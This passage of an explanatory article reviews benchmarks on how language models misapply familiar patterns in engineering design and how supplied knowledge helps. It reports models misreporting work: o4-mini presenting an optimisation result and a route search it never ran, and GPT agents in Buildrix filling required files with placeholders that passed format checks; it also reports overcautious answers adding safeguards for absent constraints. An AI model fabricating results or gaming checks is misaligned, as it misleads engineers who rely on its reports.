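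This explanation fits the base-9 results less well. GPT-4 could usually give the next number, and when Wu and colleagues put 16 worked additions in the prompt, its accuracy rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. Sixteen examples seem too few to teach the whole procedure, so they probably helped the model use an ability it already had. This evidence is not conclusive, because giving the next number is easier than carrying digits, and the examples spelled out the steps.

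The altered riddles are a better test because they require only elementary knowledge, such as how to add three days to Friday, which leading models in 2026 surely have. In another of the original riddles, six people each take one egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is left in the basket because the last person took the basket with the egg still in it. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so simple subtraction gives the answer. Fascendini and colleagues found that when models got an altered riddle wrong, they had looked for a trick in 90.8% of cases.

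They also checked whether memory was responsible by giving each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is a correlation, and famous riddles may differ from obscure ones in other ways, but missing knowledge alone would not easily explain it.

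Memorization alone did not determine how well models handled the altered riddles. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the original riddles almost word for word, but Claude answered 35% of the altered riddles correctly and Gemini 86%. Gemini looked for a trick in about 98% of the originals and only 3% of the altered versions. The study does not establish why Gemini differed. Its results show that a model can memorize a familiar solution and still set it aside, so frequency in the training text does not make the error inevitable.

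Text in the form of a riddle nearly always contains a trick, so the other models arguably made a sensible bet by looking for one. Fascendini and colleagues consider this defence but maintain that their finding stands, because the models still did not work out what the question required. The defence relies on the same reasoning as the 20-to-1 calculation, which does not help someone whose problem is the exception.

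*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) reached a similar view using 100 everyday questions in 20 categories. One question adapts the car wash question to a boat that needs repair at a dock 100 metres along the shore. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, scored 80.3% overall. In the category that includes the boat question, the average was 40% and the best score was 73%. GPT-4o and its smaller version lowered that average by getting every question in the category wrong.

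Tang concludes that the models know a boat must be present for its repair but fail to use that knowledge. This is plausible, but Tang did not ask the models about the underlying facts separately, as Hu and colleagues did with their biographies, so the results do not establish it.

The easiest category, at 95%, was about exponential growth, such as the puzzle of lily pads that double daily until they cover a pond. People used to fall for that puzzle, but explanations of it are now common, and Tang suggests that models have learned from them. If so, the once surprising answer is now familiar, and famous traps are poor tests of a model. An engineer can better test whether a model notices decisive conditions by making up a new case from their own field.

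### Whether people make the same error

Psychologists call the human version of this mistake the *Einstellung effect*, the tendency to keep using a method that worked on earlier problems when a new one calls for something else. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with water jars. With jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, you can measure 100 by filling the largest and pouring off 21, then 3, then 3 again. After several problems that this routine solves, Luchins gave people jars of 23, 49 and 3 and asked them to measure 20. The routine still works, but many people missed the much quicker method of filling the first jar and pouring off 3. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the routine gives 42, but the short method works.

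People may also misapply familiar solutions, but the riddle study suggests that language models differ from people in this respect. Fascendini and colleagues gave six riddles each to 100 adults, who solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions. The models showed the reverse pattern, solving 84.9% of the originals and 50.7% of the altered versions. When people failed on an original, it was most often because they had taken it literally.

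The human results show that the altered riddles are not harder in themselves, so difficulty cannot explain the models' drop. They are much less informative about the Einstellung effect, which depends on having learned a method first. Most participants had no stored solution to misapply, and the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle. In a fair comparison, people would learn the tricks before seeing the altered versions.

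An engineer reviewing a model's solution has probably studied some of the textbooks in the model's training data, and so may accept the same familiar method. The reviewer's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than a check of the method's assumptions.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Many models can now write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, which helps overall but unevenly. In 2023, the usual way to get such steps was to add "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. In the study by Wu and colleagues, adding that sentence raised GPT-4's accuracy at base-9 addition from 23.4% to 38.6% but lowered its accuracy at base-8 addition from 82.3% to 60.2%.

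Training a model to reason helped more. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the earlier tests on o1, which OpenAI had trained this way. On five tasks, o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions, whereas the older models showed large gaps between them. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words, a rare request, with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters. But it took far more steps with second letters, which suggests that the extra reasoning made up for a lack of familiarity.

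The gap came back when the tasks got harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was worse at sorting the words into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

Results from 2026 on extended reasoning are mixed. In *BrainBench*, it raised scores by 3.0 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.3 for GPT-5.4. Tang also reports that it lowered scores in some categories, including a drop of 26.7 points for GPT-5.4 on questions about everyday physics, and attributes this to overthinking. However, each category has only five questions, and the published totals imply three attempts at each, although the paper states ten, so the 26.7-point drop would be only four answers out of 15. The study of altered riddles doesn't test the effect of extended reasoning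 because none of its models used it. In SimulCost, a benchmark for choosing simulator settings, more reasoning effort had no measurable effect.

Extra reasoning steps may not be enough. In the letter puzzles, models wrote out a correct intermediate result and then continued with the wrong method. A model could likewise recheck its algebra for the runaway plant and never check the sign of the pole. More reasoning helps if the model uses some of it to examine the method's assumptions. An engineer can ask the model to list what the method requires and compare each requirement with the problem before calculating anything. This is a sensible precaution, but none of these studies tested it on a design, so its success rate is unknown.

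## The forms the error takes and how often they appear

Researchers can isolate a misapplied pattern with ciphers and riddles, but in engineering work it appears inside a design, mixed with other faults. *Toward Engineering AGI* introduced a good source of such cases in 2025, the EngDesign benchmark. Each model had to write out its reasoning along with its design, and the reasoning often shows where the model used a familiar solution.

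### Scores on design tasks

EngDesign has 101 tasks from nine fields: operating systems, computer architecture, control, mechanical systems, structures, digital hardware, analog circuits, robotics and signal processing. More than 40 contributors proposed 186 tasks, and reviewers rejected 85 of them for reasons such as unclear wording or goals that no design could meet. Each remaining task has a reference design that meets every requirement, along with a program that tests the model's design, usually by simulation. For a controller, the program might compute the system's response to a new target and measure the overshoot. The program reports pass or fail and a score out of 100.

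Twelve models had three attempts at each task. OpenAI's o3 did best, passing 34.38%, while GPT-4o passed 15.68%. Results varied widely between fields. With high reasoning effort, o3 passed 69% in robotics and 29% in mechanical systems, the highest pass rate in each field. No model produced a circuit that met its specification in any of the five analog circuit tasks, though Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 31 points out of 100 on them because the scoring gives partial credit.

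In a second experiment, four of the models revised their designs on 71 of the tasks. After each attempt, the model received its previous design, the score, the measured performance and the test program's log, and proposed an improved version. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60% of the tasks. Some of that gain may come from having more attempts. In the main test, o3 passed all three times on only 61% of the tasks that it passed at least once, so chance plays a part. In analog circuit design, no model produced a passing design even after ten rounds, although the measurements showed what was wrong with the circuits.

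Newer models have since replaced all twelve, so these scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform. Other tests from 2026 suggest that design work remains hard. Claude Opus 5 scored 44.7 out of 100 on *EngiWorld*, which uses professional engineering software. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported a best score of 12% on tasks from 11 fields. These include chip and hardware design, but also fields such as law and finance, so the 12% is not a score for engineering alone. Later that month, GPT-6.2 Astra took first place on the benchmark's 206 tasks, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

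Epoch AI tests models on the work of its own staff. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October 2026 test in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports a test a month later of six models, including two that had just come out. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are almost level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. An engineer choosing between two models with similar benchmark scores may therefore find that they perform very differently in practice.

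### Forms that show in the method

The simplest form is *a standard value whatever the conditions*. In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) asked three models to write parts of the planning documents for Bulldog, an imaginary unmanned ground vehicle that a US defence university uses in teaching. Asked for an environmental attribute, an early version of Claude specified operation from −20 to +60 °C, although the prompt had not mentioned temperature or said where the vehicle would serve. The range is common in equipment specifications and may suit many vehicles, but one used in the Arctic would need a lower limit. Models also repeated default values in SimulCost, the benchmark for simulator settings.

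A reader can suspect that a value is a default when nothing in the brief leads to it. The reader can check by adding a condition that should change the value, such as an Arctic winter, and asking again in a fresh conversation. If the value stays the same, the model is not using the condition.

*A textbook method left unadapted* is harder to spot, because the method is sound. One EngDesign task describes a flat rectangular block, 6 units long and 1 high, supported at both ends, with a load a third of the way along. The model has to remove at least three-quarters of the material and arrange the rest so that the block stays as stiff as possible. Engineers call this topology optimisation. They use a program that divides the block into small elements, about 8,000 here, and repeatedly adjusts how much material each one holds.

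OpenAI's o4-mini presented a compliance of 0.061 as the result of a topology optimisation it had not run. Compliance measures how much a structure gives under its load. The model used the textbook formula for the bending of a solid beam, which gave a deflection of 0.00305 under a load of 5. It multiplied the two to get a compliance of 0.0153, then divided by 0.25, the fraction of material left, to get 0.061.

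The task also supplied settings for the optimisation program, such as a filter radius and an exponent, which the beam formula doesn't use. Unused data are often a sign of this form of the error, since a textbook method may need fewer facts than the problem contains. Some briefs do include irrelevant facts, so it helps to ask why each unused one doesn't matter.

*A silent simplifying assumption* can occur in a single step. When o4-mini divided by 0.25, it remarked that stiffness roughly scales with the amount of material, but did not say when that is true. It is true of a beam that keeps its height and becomes a quarter as wide, which keeps a quarter of its stiffness. But material near the top and bottom edges resists bending far better than material in the middle, so a good design puts most of it there. Two strips along the edges, each an eighth of the beam's height, would keep 1 − 0.75³,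 or 58%, of the solid beam's bending stiffness. A real structure would keep less, because some material has to connect the strips. The shortcut assumes uniform thinning, although the purpose of the task is to do better than that.

Words such as "roughly", "negligible" and "close to" deserve attention when no estimate of the error follows them. The reader can ask what would have to be true for that step in the reasoning to hold. In PhysDesignBench, a benchmark for designing whole devices, the same question applies to a thermal calibration done in isolation.

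One form of the error is *using a familiar tool in place of the required one*. An EngDesign robotics task is to find the length of a route for a car-like vehicle on a map with obstacles. It requires Hybrid A*, a search method that builds a route from short arcs the vehicle can drive. o4-mini instead calculated the straight-line distance, 49.96 metres, and estimated that this differed from the real route's length by only about 0.05 metres.

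The model never used the map, but its answer would be wrong even without obstacles. The vehicle starts facing west, and its goal lies to the west and somewhat to the south. It must arrive facing north, and its minimum turning radius is 8 metres. If it only drives forwards, it has to pass south of the goal and turn back north. The shortest such route is about 59 metres, so the model's answer would be off by about 9 metres.

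A search of this sort leaves traces, such as a log, a file or a list of points along the route. Missing traces are a better sign that no search was run than anything in the wording of the answer. In this test, o4-mini apparently had no planning software to run, and its reply should have stated this. The Buildrix benchmark provides more cases of tool substitution.

### Forms that show in the course of the work

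*Attachment to the first concept* is known as design fixation in research on human designers. *ChatGPT as an inventor* (Ege, Øvrebø and colleagues, 2024) describes an October 2023 contest in which teams had 48 hours to build a device that would fire a foam dart as far as possible. Five teams of engineering students competed against a sixth, whose two members built whatever ChatGPT told them to.

ChatGPT first chose air pressure, then switched to a spring when the team reported trouble with the parts. The spring launcher eventually reached 12 metres in practice, but further changes brought little improvement. ChatGPT kept suggesting refinements and moved to a new concept only when the organisers told the team to ask for one. The team went back to the spring for the final and came second with 14.8 metres. The winners, who had used air pressure, reached 37.66 metres.

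ChatGPT therefore stuck to the first concept that worked, rather than the first it had proposed. The models it ran on are long out of date, but Hong found something similar when testing current models on research tasks, where they reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

An example in the prompt can have the same effect as a first concept. One EngDesign task is to design a folded-cascode amplifier, which needs about twenty transistors. The prompt includes a five-transistor circuit to show the file format, with a warning that its structure is wrong for the task. o4-mini produced an eight-transistor circuit with no signal path from the inputs to the output. Anyone who traced the connections could have rejected it before running a simulation.

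When a model is fixated, the dimensions and details change from one version of a design to the next, but the working principle stays the same, and the model gives no reason for preferring it. A simple precaution is to ask for two designs based on different principles before developing either. Ege and colleagues recommend this from experience with this one contest, but they did not test it separately.

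*Unsupported numbers and premature detail* often occur together. In the Bulldog documents, Claude priced one vehicle at $383 million, while the experts' document gave $0.60 million. In a separate answer, Claude put the cost of owning the whole fleet at $25 million, compared with the experts' $3,500 million. Claude's cost for the whole fleet was therefore about a fifteenth of its price for one vehicle.

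Both answers looked professional, with a limit, a target and a statement of how the figures treated inflation. The prompts contained no cost data, so a human expert would also have needed another source. The error is supplying a number without a basis or a warning. Contradictions between related numbers reveal this form of the error, and an engineer can check whether the cost, mass or power of the parts adds up to that of the whole.

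Topcu and colleagues also measured how closely the models' text resembled the experts', using a program that scores similarity from 0 to 1. Adding a length limit to each prompt raised Claude's score from 0.0003 to 0.9932. The text with that near-perfect score included the $383 million vehicle.

Premature detail means settling something before anyone has the information to settle it. Thirty-five of the questions asked what the vehicle should be capable of, at a stage when engineers are still describing needs. In more than half of the answers, Claude wrote firm requirements. For example, it gave a temperature range where the experts had asked only for compliance with environmental law and treaties. Topcu and colleagues point to the word "shall", which marks a binding requirement, but this is an unreliable sign because the word also appears in the experts' document, for example where it sets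 the vehicle's price. Asking what analysis supports a detail is more useful.

A model may work out the details of an unworkable request instead of refusing it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks*, Heesch, Eilermann and colleagues (2025) asked four models more than 100 questions about products and production plants. Some questions proposed an absurd design, such as one with a grossly overpowered motor, and a good answer had to object. On these questions, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 each scored 0.25, GPT-4o scored 0.38 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.63, where 1 represents a senior engineer's answer.

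These scores count only the worst of several answers to each question, and they appear to rest on four questions, so the differences between the models mean little. But Heesch and colleagues saw the same tendency more widely. When the correct answer was a plain "no", the models often expanded the use case and gave a more complicated, wrong answer. They may have learned to give a solution by default because textbook problems nearly always have one, but the study did not test this.

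Suppose someone asks for a 10 watt-hour battery that will run a 50-watt motor for an hour. The job takes 50 watt-hours, so no such battery exists. A model might describe a system that runs the motor at a fifth of its power, or for 12 minutes. Either could be a sensible suggestion if the model first explains that the original request is impossible. Otherwise, it has solved a different problem without telling the user. Readers can usually spot the change by comparing the figures in the answer with those in the request.

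### What the failure labels count

The EngDesign study comes closest to showing how often each form occurs. It labelled the errors in three models' failed designs by hand. One label, overreliance on prior knowledge, is close to a misapplied pattern and covers memorised or textbook solutions that the model did not adapt to the task. The table gives the full results for two of the models.

| Label | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
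|---|---|---|
| Missing domain knowledge | 31.9% | 30.7% |
| Violated constraint | 31.9% | 36.0% |
| Overreliance on prior knowledge | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Hallucination | 12.4% | 13.2% |
| Computation error | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Other | 1.7% | 2.6% |

For the third model, o4-mini, overreliance on prior knowledge accounted for 18.8% of the failures and computation errors for 9.0%. Because the shares for computation errors were low, checking the arithmetic would probably have caught few of these failures.

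Misapplied patterns account for between a tenth and a fifth of the labels, not of the failures, since one failed design could receive several labels and each column adds up to 100%. The share of failures affected can be much higher. *Toward Engineering AGI* analyses six failures in detail and gives them 15 labels. Overreliance on prior knowledge accounts for 4 of the 15 labels (27%) but applies to 4 of the 6 failures (67%). The six are chosen examples, so neither figure is an estimate for the whole benchmark.

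The labels also mix causes with results. A design that misses a stated requirement counts as a constraint violation, whatever the reason. In one of the six failures, which involved a small teaching processor, the prompt required the instruction that loads a value from memory to update the condition codes. These are status bits that show whether the latest result was negative, zero or positive. o4-mini switched that update off, and the researchers labeled the failure as both a violated constraint and missing domain knowledge. But an ordinary load leaves such bits unchanged on the widely used x86 and ARM processors. o4-mini may have learned that behavior as a default and applied it here, in which case the failure was also a misapplied pattern.

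The straight-line route may also be missing from the count. Its only label is hallucination, because the model attributed its result to a search it had not performed. That label is correct, but the model also used a familiar formula that was wrong here because of the vehicle's turning circle.

In other cases, the researchers may have applied the overreliance label too readily. They blame one controller failure partly on a textbook habit, because o4-mini divided the top and bottom of a transfer function by 3.3166. They say this changed the strength of the controller. But dividing both by the same number leaves the function's value unchanged, so this step did not cause the failure. At the frequency for which the task specified the controller, the controller multiplies a signal by 5.68 both before and after the division.

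The analysis of a small wheeled robot has a similar problem, because the slips it lists do not explain why o4-mini's design failed. The robot had to reach 3 metres per second, climb a 10-degree slope and run for half an hour. The model added air resistance that the task had not asked for, which the researchers class as overreliance on prior knowledge. It also slightly overstated the rolling resistance on the slope and used a motor speed of 3,056 revolutions per minute where the task gave 4,000. The first two slips made the model plan for a heavier load than the real one, so they cannot have left the robot too weak. The third does no harm either, since the chosen gears give a top speed of 3.9 metres per second at the motor speed in the task.

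The failure may have a different cause, one missing from the analysis. The task gave the motor an efficiency of 80%. If the test program reduces the torque by that factor, the wheels receive 1.92 newton-metres, but climbing the slope takes about 2.08, so the robot would fail to climb.

For the amplifier with eight transistors, the researchers again recorded overreliance on prior knowledge, but that knowledge came from the example in the prompt. This fault calls for a different remedy, because an engineer can remove a misleading example from a prompt but not a textbook from a model's training.

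The range from 10.5% to 18.8% therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often models misapply a familiar pattern. The large share attributed to missing domain knowledge is also uncertain, because a reader cannot tell from a failed design whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

Interpreting a whole project afterwards is no easier. Ege and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT abandoned a promising concept too early, but also that it showed fixation. Both descriptions fit parts of the contest, yet they suggest opposite remedies. A simpler explanation also fits, that ChatGPT followed the latest message, changing course when the team reported a failure and refining the design when the team reported progress. ChatGPT dropped the air-pressure concept after the team reported a broken pump and mismatched fittings, so the switch may have been less hasty than it looks.

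### Testing for a cause

Heesch and colleagues tested whether the description of the data affects a model's forecasts. They gave the four models 30 past readings from an electrical transformer and asked for the next ten. In one version of the prompt, they replaced the correct description with a wrong one. The forecasting error changed by between −4% and +8%, depending on the model, so the description had little influence on accuracy.

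The models did not forecast well from the readings alone, although they might reasonably have relied on them more than on the description. Their errors were about three times as large as those of a small program built for forecasting. On a simpler dataset from a simulated tank system, the wrong description nearly doubled Llama 3.3's error but made almost no difference to Qwen2.5's. A model may therefore use a description in one task and ignore it in another.

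An engineer can test a design the same way by reversing the condition in doubt and leaving the rest of the brief alone. For the teaching processor, the engineer would run the task again but require that a load leave the condition codes unchanged. If o4-mini switches the update off both times, the requirement probably had no effect on its answer. If it switches the update on when the requirement forbids it, the model has probably misread the requirement. Each version needs several runs because the answers vary by chance. A separate question about what the load instruction does on this processor would help show whether the model knew the rule it broke.

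## Giving the model the domain knowledge it lacks

Engineers can supply knowledge in several ways, whether a model lacks a rule or knows it but fails to use it. The table lists these ways roughly in order of effort.

| Way of supplying knowledge | What it can correct | What it costs | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the decisive condition in the request | A condition the model overlooks | Little, but the engineer must already know the condition | The model gives it too little weight, or applies it where it doesn't hold |
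| Give an expert's method | A poor order of work, missing checks | The expert's time | The model follows the method where it no longer fits |
| Attach standards and manuals | Wrong definitions, limits and commands | Long prompts | The model misses the one rule that matters |
| Retrieve passages automatically | The same, when there is too much to attach | Building and testing a search system | The search returns a similar case with a different decisive condition |
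| Show past cases | Unfamiliar formats and structures | Finding cases and confirming that they worked | The model copies features that don't suit the new case |
| Train further on field data | A language or tool the model barely knows | Verified examples, computing time, and a repeat for each new model | The training cases become a new learned default |

### Stating the decisive condition

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to state a condition explicitly. They wrote 100 questions about everyday choices, like the car wash question, and a second version of each that changed one fact to reverse the right answer, such as replacing a couch with a lamp. Another version stated the prerequisite, for example that the couch is far too heavy to carry. A control version instead added an irrelevant clause of the same length about the couch's fabric cover.

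Stating the prerequisite instead of an irrelevant clause raised the share of right answers by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. The other seven models gained at most 7 points, but they already answered correctly at least 92% of the time without the prerequisite.

Those stronger models more often made the opposite mistake. When the constraint was absent, the ten models still chose the cautious option in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with 10% for human raters. In engineering, this error would produce a design that works but has extra safeguards against a condition that doesn't exist.

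General instructions to be careful did little. The researchers tried three of them on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved a model's ability to tell the twins apart, by just 4 points. One instruction asked for a list of the conditions necessary for the goal. With it, GPT-5.4 was no better at noticing real constraints and applied absent ones 5 points more often. Asking a model what its method requires may therefore not improve its answer, though an engineer who reads the list may still spot a requirement that isn't met.

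Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, examined the internal activity of two open models. Small programs could tell from each model's activity whether the constraint applied, with more than 88% accuracy. Replacing some of that activity with activity from another prompt corrected one model's decision but had almost no effect on the other's. The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to use it. If they are right, stating the consequence in the prompt ("the plant is unstable, so the controller must not cancel its pole") seems more promising than adding more textbook material, but neither study tested such a sentence on a design.

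### Clearer requests in Buildrix

The *Buildrix* benchmark, by Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2026), varies the request on complete jobs in building engineering. Its pilot has eight tasks from projects that practitioners had already finished, such as calibrating a building's thermal model, modelling a heat pump, predicting occupancy and collecting weather data. Each task comes in up to three versions:

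1. The practitioner's initial request, written as if for a colleague.
2. A structured request. A language model questioned the practitioner until seven things were clear: the objective, inputs, software, settings, deliverables, scoring and rules for retrying.
3. The structured request plus the practitioner's advice, which could include a procedure, common mistakes and reference code.

Six models from Anthropic's Claude 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 families attempted the tasks as agents. With the structured request, they averaged 78 points out of 100, compared with 84 for the engineers. The models took 9 minutes on average, while the engineers had reported taking 8 to 160 hours.

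The change from the first version to the second made the largest difference. On matched runs, the mean score rose from 27 to 75 and the success rate from 5% to 76%. A grading model attributed 101 of the 120 failures on initial requests to unclear requirements, but none of the failures on structured requests.

Few of those 101 failures came from misapplied patterns. In most, the agent had done reasonable engineering but delivered it in the wrong form, such as one combined file where the checker expected seven daily ones. All nine Claude runs on the weather task retrieved the correct data and failed because the request hadn't mentioned coordinate columns. The structured request also told agents how the scoring worked, which was the subject of 30% of the clarifying questions. The jump from 27 to 75 is therefore weak evidence that clearer requests improve engineering judgement, though it is good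 evidence that they save work, since the clarification took practitioners a median of only 65 minutes.

Thirty runs still failed with the structured request, and the grader attributed 11 of those failures to the computing environment. One task required EnergyPlus, a simulator of energy use in buildings. The GPT agents replaced it with surrogate models, simpler approximations of the simulation. Eight structured runs delivered surrogate results, with a placeholder in place of the packaged simulation model. The Claude agents, however, searched the machine, found an installed copy of EnergyPlus and scored 100 on every structured run.

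On the weather task, the GPT agents could not reach the data source because they had no network access. In nine runs, they filled the required files with placeholder values, which passed the format checks and earned 50 points. Jiang and colleagues say the affected runs need repeating in a working environment, so these cases are not a fair comparison of the two companies' models. More domain knowledge would not have helped, because the agents lacked a tool. An engineer can avoid this failure by starting the simulator from the agent's workspace before handing over the task, and by telling the agent to stop if the simulator is missing.

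### Giving an expert's method

The practitioners' advice made the results slightly worse. Failures rose from 30 to 45 in almost the same number of runs, and the success rate fell from 79% to 68%. Execution mistakes rose from 9 to 15 and weak methods from 6 to 10. Environment failures also rose, from 11 to 15, though it is harder to see how the advice could have caused those.

The advice lowered the mean score on six tasks and raised it on two. Eight tasks are too few to establish that expert advice does harm on average, because a fair coin tossed eight times lands heads at least six times in about one of every seven tries. The individual tasks are more informative. In one, agents had to choose a thermal model for a building, and the advice encouraged heavier testing and a more complex type of model. Successes fell from 12 out of 18 runs to 6.

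In the heat pump task, 15 of the 18 runs that had the engineer's workflow followed it step by step and got his score, 94.4. Eleven runs, at most three of which had the workflow, checked how the model's errors varied with outdoor temperature. They discovered that the heat pump operated in a different mode at low outdoor temperatures, and they scored between 99.5 and 100. The misapplied pattern in this task came from the expert, whose method missed that decisive condition.

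*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a large benefit from expert guidance. It tested "skills", packages of instructions, scripts and reference material that an agent can open as it works. Skills written by people raised the average pass rate on 87 tasks from 33.9% to 50.5%. On the 14 tasks about industrial and physical systems, it rose from 23.9% to 39.6%.

Two features of the studies may explain much of the disagreement. *SkillsBench* excluded tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so its reported average gain is probably larger than an engineer should expect. Some of its most useful skills also supplied details such as the exact file format the checker inspected. In *Buildrix*, the structured request had already supplied those details, so the expert's advice had less to add.

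Skills made 13 of the 87 tasks worse, including the design of an adaptive cruise control. There, the skill steered agents towards a heavier optimisation procedure and away from a simpler route to a valid answer. The drop was only 5.6 points, or about 3 runs out of 54. Li, Liu and colleagues attribute such losses to skills that prescribe one correct procedure with no guidance on where it applies. They recommend including limits and a simpler fallback in every skill.

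Agents that first wrote skills for themselves scored 8 to 12 points lower than agents with no skills. They often never opened the skills they had written. In one task, a self-written skill listed a 3D scan's units as millimetres, and two runs applied its conversion and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The benchmark's checker later accepted the millimetre reading as well, so the task may have been ambiguous. Even so, both runs had treated an assumption as fact because it was written in a reference file.

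### Attaching formulas, standards and manuals

*EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how much it helps a model when someone picks out exactly the knowledge a problem needs. It rewrites engineering problems in three ways. The first changes the wording or the numbers, so that a memorised answer is less useful. The second makes the same changes and adds the relevant formulas, constants and unit conversions. The third leaves only the mathematics. The table shows the average accuracy of 16 models.

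| Version of the problem | One-step problems | Multi-step problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9% | 66.6% |
| Wording or numbers changed | 81.5% | 61.6% |
| Changed, with the needed knowledge added | 85.5% | 68.6% |
| Mathematics only | 89.4% | 79.2% |

On multi-step problems, adding the knowledge raised scores by 7 points, and restating the problems as pure mathematics raised them by nearly 11 more. One example explains the second gain. The model has to estimate the length of a floating platform that is 2 metres wide and sinks 1 centimetre under a load of 60 kilograms. In the mathematical version, it only has to calculate 60/(2 × 0.01 × 1000), which is 3. That expression already accounts for the fact that the displaced water must weigh as much as the load. Much of the difficulty was in working out the expression, which the model still has to do when it is given a list of formulas.

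The 7 points are probably more than a whole manual would add, because the rewriter had already selected the right formulas. In *SkillsBench*, the longest documentation, which only five tasks had, raised the pass rate by 0.7 points, while short and medium-length documents raised it by 19 to 21.5 points. An engineer should therefore paste in the paragraph that defines a setting and attach the full manual only as a backup.

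The models tested in *EngiBench* date from 2025 or earlier, and the weakest gained most from the added knowledge. On multi-step problems, the small model Qwen2.5-7B gained 16.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 2.4. Systems and control problems improved least. The benchmark also has 43 open-ended problems that resemble design work more closely, but Zhou and colleagues did not make versions of those with added knowledge.

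### Retrieving passages and past cases

When a collection is too large to attach, a retrieval program can search it and put the closest matches into the prompt. *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval on OpenFOAM, a free program that simulates fluid flow. An agent had to write the input files from a description of a flow, and the benchmark compared the simulated result with a reference.

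When Foam-Agent could retrieve similar cases, 84% of its simulations ran on 110 variations of tutorial cases, up from 47% without retrieval. The share that also gave an accurate flow rose only from 25% to 34%. The agent evidently learned more about the format than about the physics from the retrieved files. On 16 harder cases that don't resemble the tutorials, its accurate results rose from two to four with retrieval, while a second agent's fell from three to two. Both agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model.

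*Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research* (2026) reports that a newer agent, FlamePilot, had access to the tutorial files and did better on the same 16 cases. All 16 of its simulations ran, but only 7 were accurate. A simulation that runs is therefore poor evidence that the retrieved example suited the case.

Retrieval can supply a structure that a model leaves out. *AnalogRetriever* (2026) gives two examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed all five attempts at an amplifier because it omitted the feedback that keeps a sensitive point at a usable voltage. It succeeded all five times when given a standard amplifier circuit as a reference. GPT-5.4-mini left the feedback loop of an oscillator open and also failed every time, but succeeded four times out of five with a reference. These are selected examples, and the solutions were well-known circuits. For a new kind of device, there may be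 no known solution to retrieve.

Searching by resemblance can also miss a small but decisive difference, as language models can. A description of the runaway plant differs from that of a stable one by a minus sign, so the closest matches could easily be pages about stable plants. Searching for the decisive condition by name ("unstable plant") should work better than searching with the whole brief. The quality of the selection matters in practice. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that skills helped substantially less when agents had to choose their own from a large collection.

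Past cases can also come from the agent's own work. *AnalogAgent* (2026) describes an agent that keeps lessons from earlier attempts in a playbook and looks them up later. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it solved 92% of 30 circuit tasks on the first attempt. Unlike the self-written skills in *SkillsBench*, these lessons were written after the agent had tried something and seen the result, so it had some chance of catching an error before recording it.

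### Training further on field data

Further training makes most sense when the model barely knows a language or tool, as with Gleam and MoonBit. *A Generalizable Framework for Building Executable Domain-Specific LLMs under Data Scarcity* (2026) reports that a model specially trained for semiconductor simulation scored 93.9% on commands for geometry and meshes, while the best general model scored 60.6%, even with retrieval. Combining further training with retrieval can reduce accuracy, which fell from 85.6% to 64.0% when the retrieved material was too broad.

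Training has also worked for design tasks that a simulator scores. *SAFTAC* (2026) trained an open model on simulated analog circuits. The model met every specification in 78.2% of attempts when allowed one revision after seeing simulation results. That was 7.8% above the best closed model. The training also transferred somewhat to five kinds of circuit it hadn't covered.

*OceanCoder* (2026) shows more clearly where the benefit stops. It trained open language models to write simulation models for ocean engineering. Before training, the open models solved none of the tasks, and ChatGPT-6 Sol solved 7.8% at the first attempt. Training on verified examples raised the rate to 46.8%, and a second stage that used a checker's verdicts as rewards raised it to 51.4%. But most of the tasks the trained model solved had familiar structures with new numbers. It solved only 11.3% of tasks that changed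 the structure itself and 3.5% of those with broader engineering requirements.

Those tasks may be harder, so the low scores don't prove that the model was reusing its training cases. But the small model trained on *BenchCAD* parts also improved most on the families it had seen, and Esfandiari, Rego and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Analog Circuit Design Continuum (ACDC)*, found limited generalisation to unseen circuits. A company that trains its own model should therefore keep whole families of designs out of the training set and test on those. A random sample of held-out cases will contain mostly familiar structures, so the score will overstate how well the model handles unfamiliar ones.

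### How supplied knowledge becomes a new default

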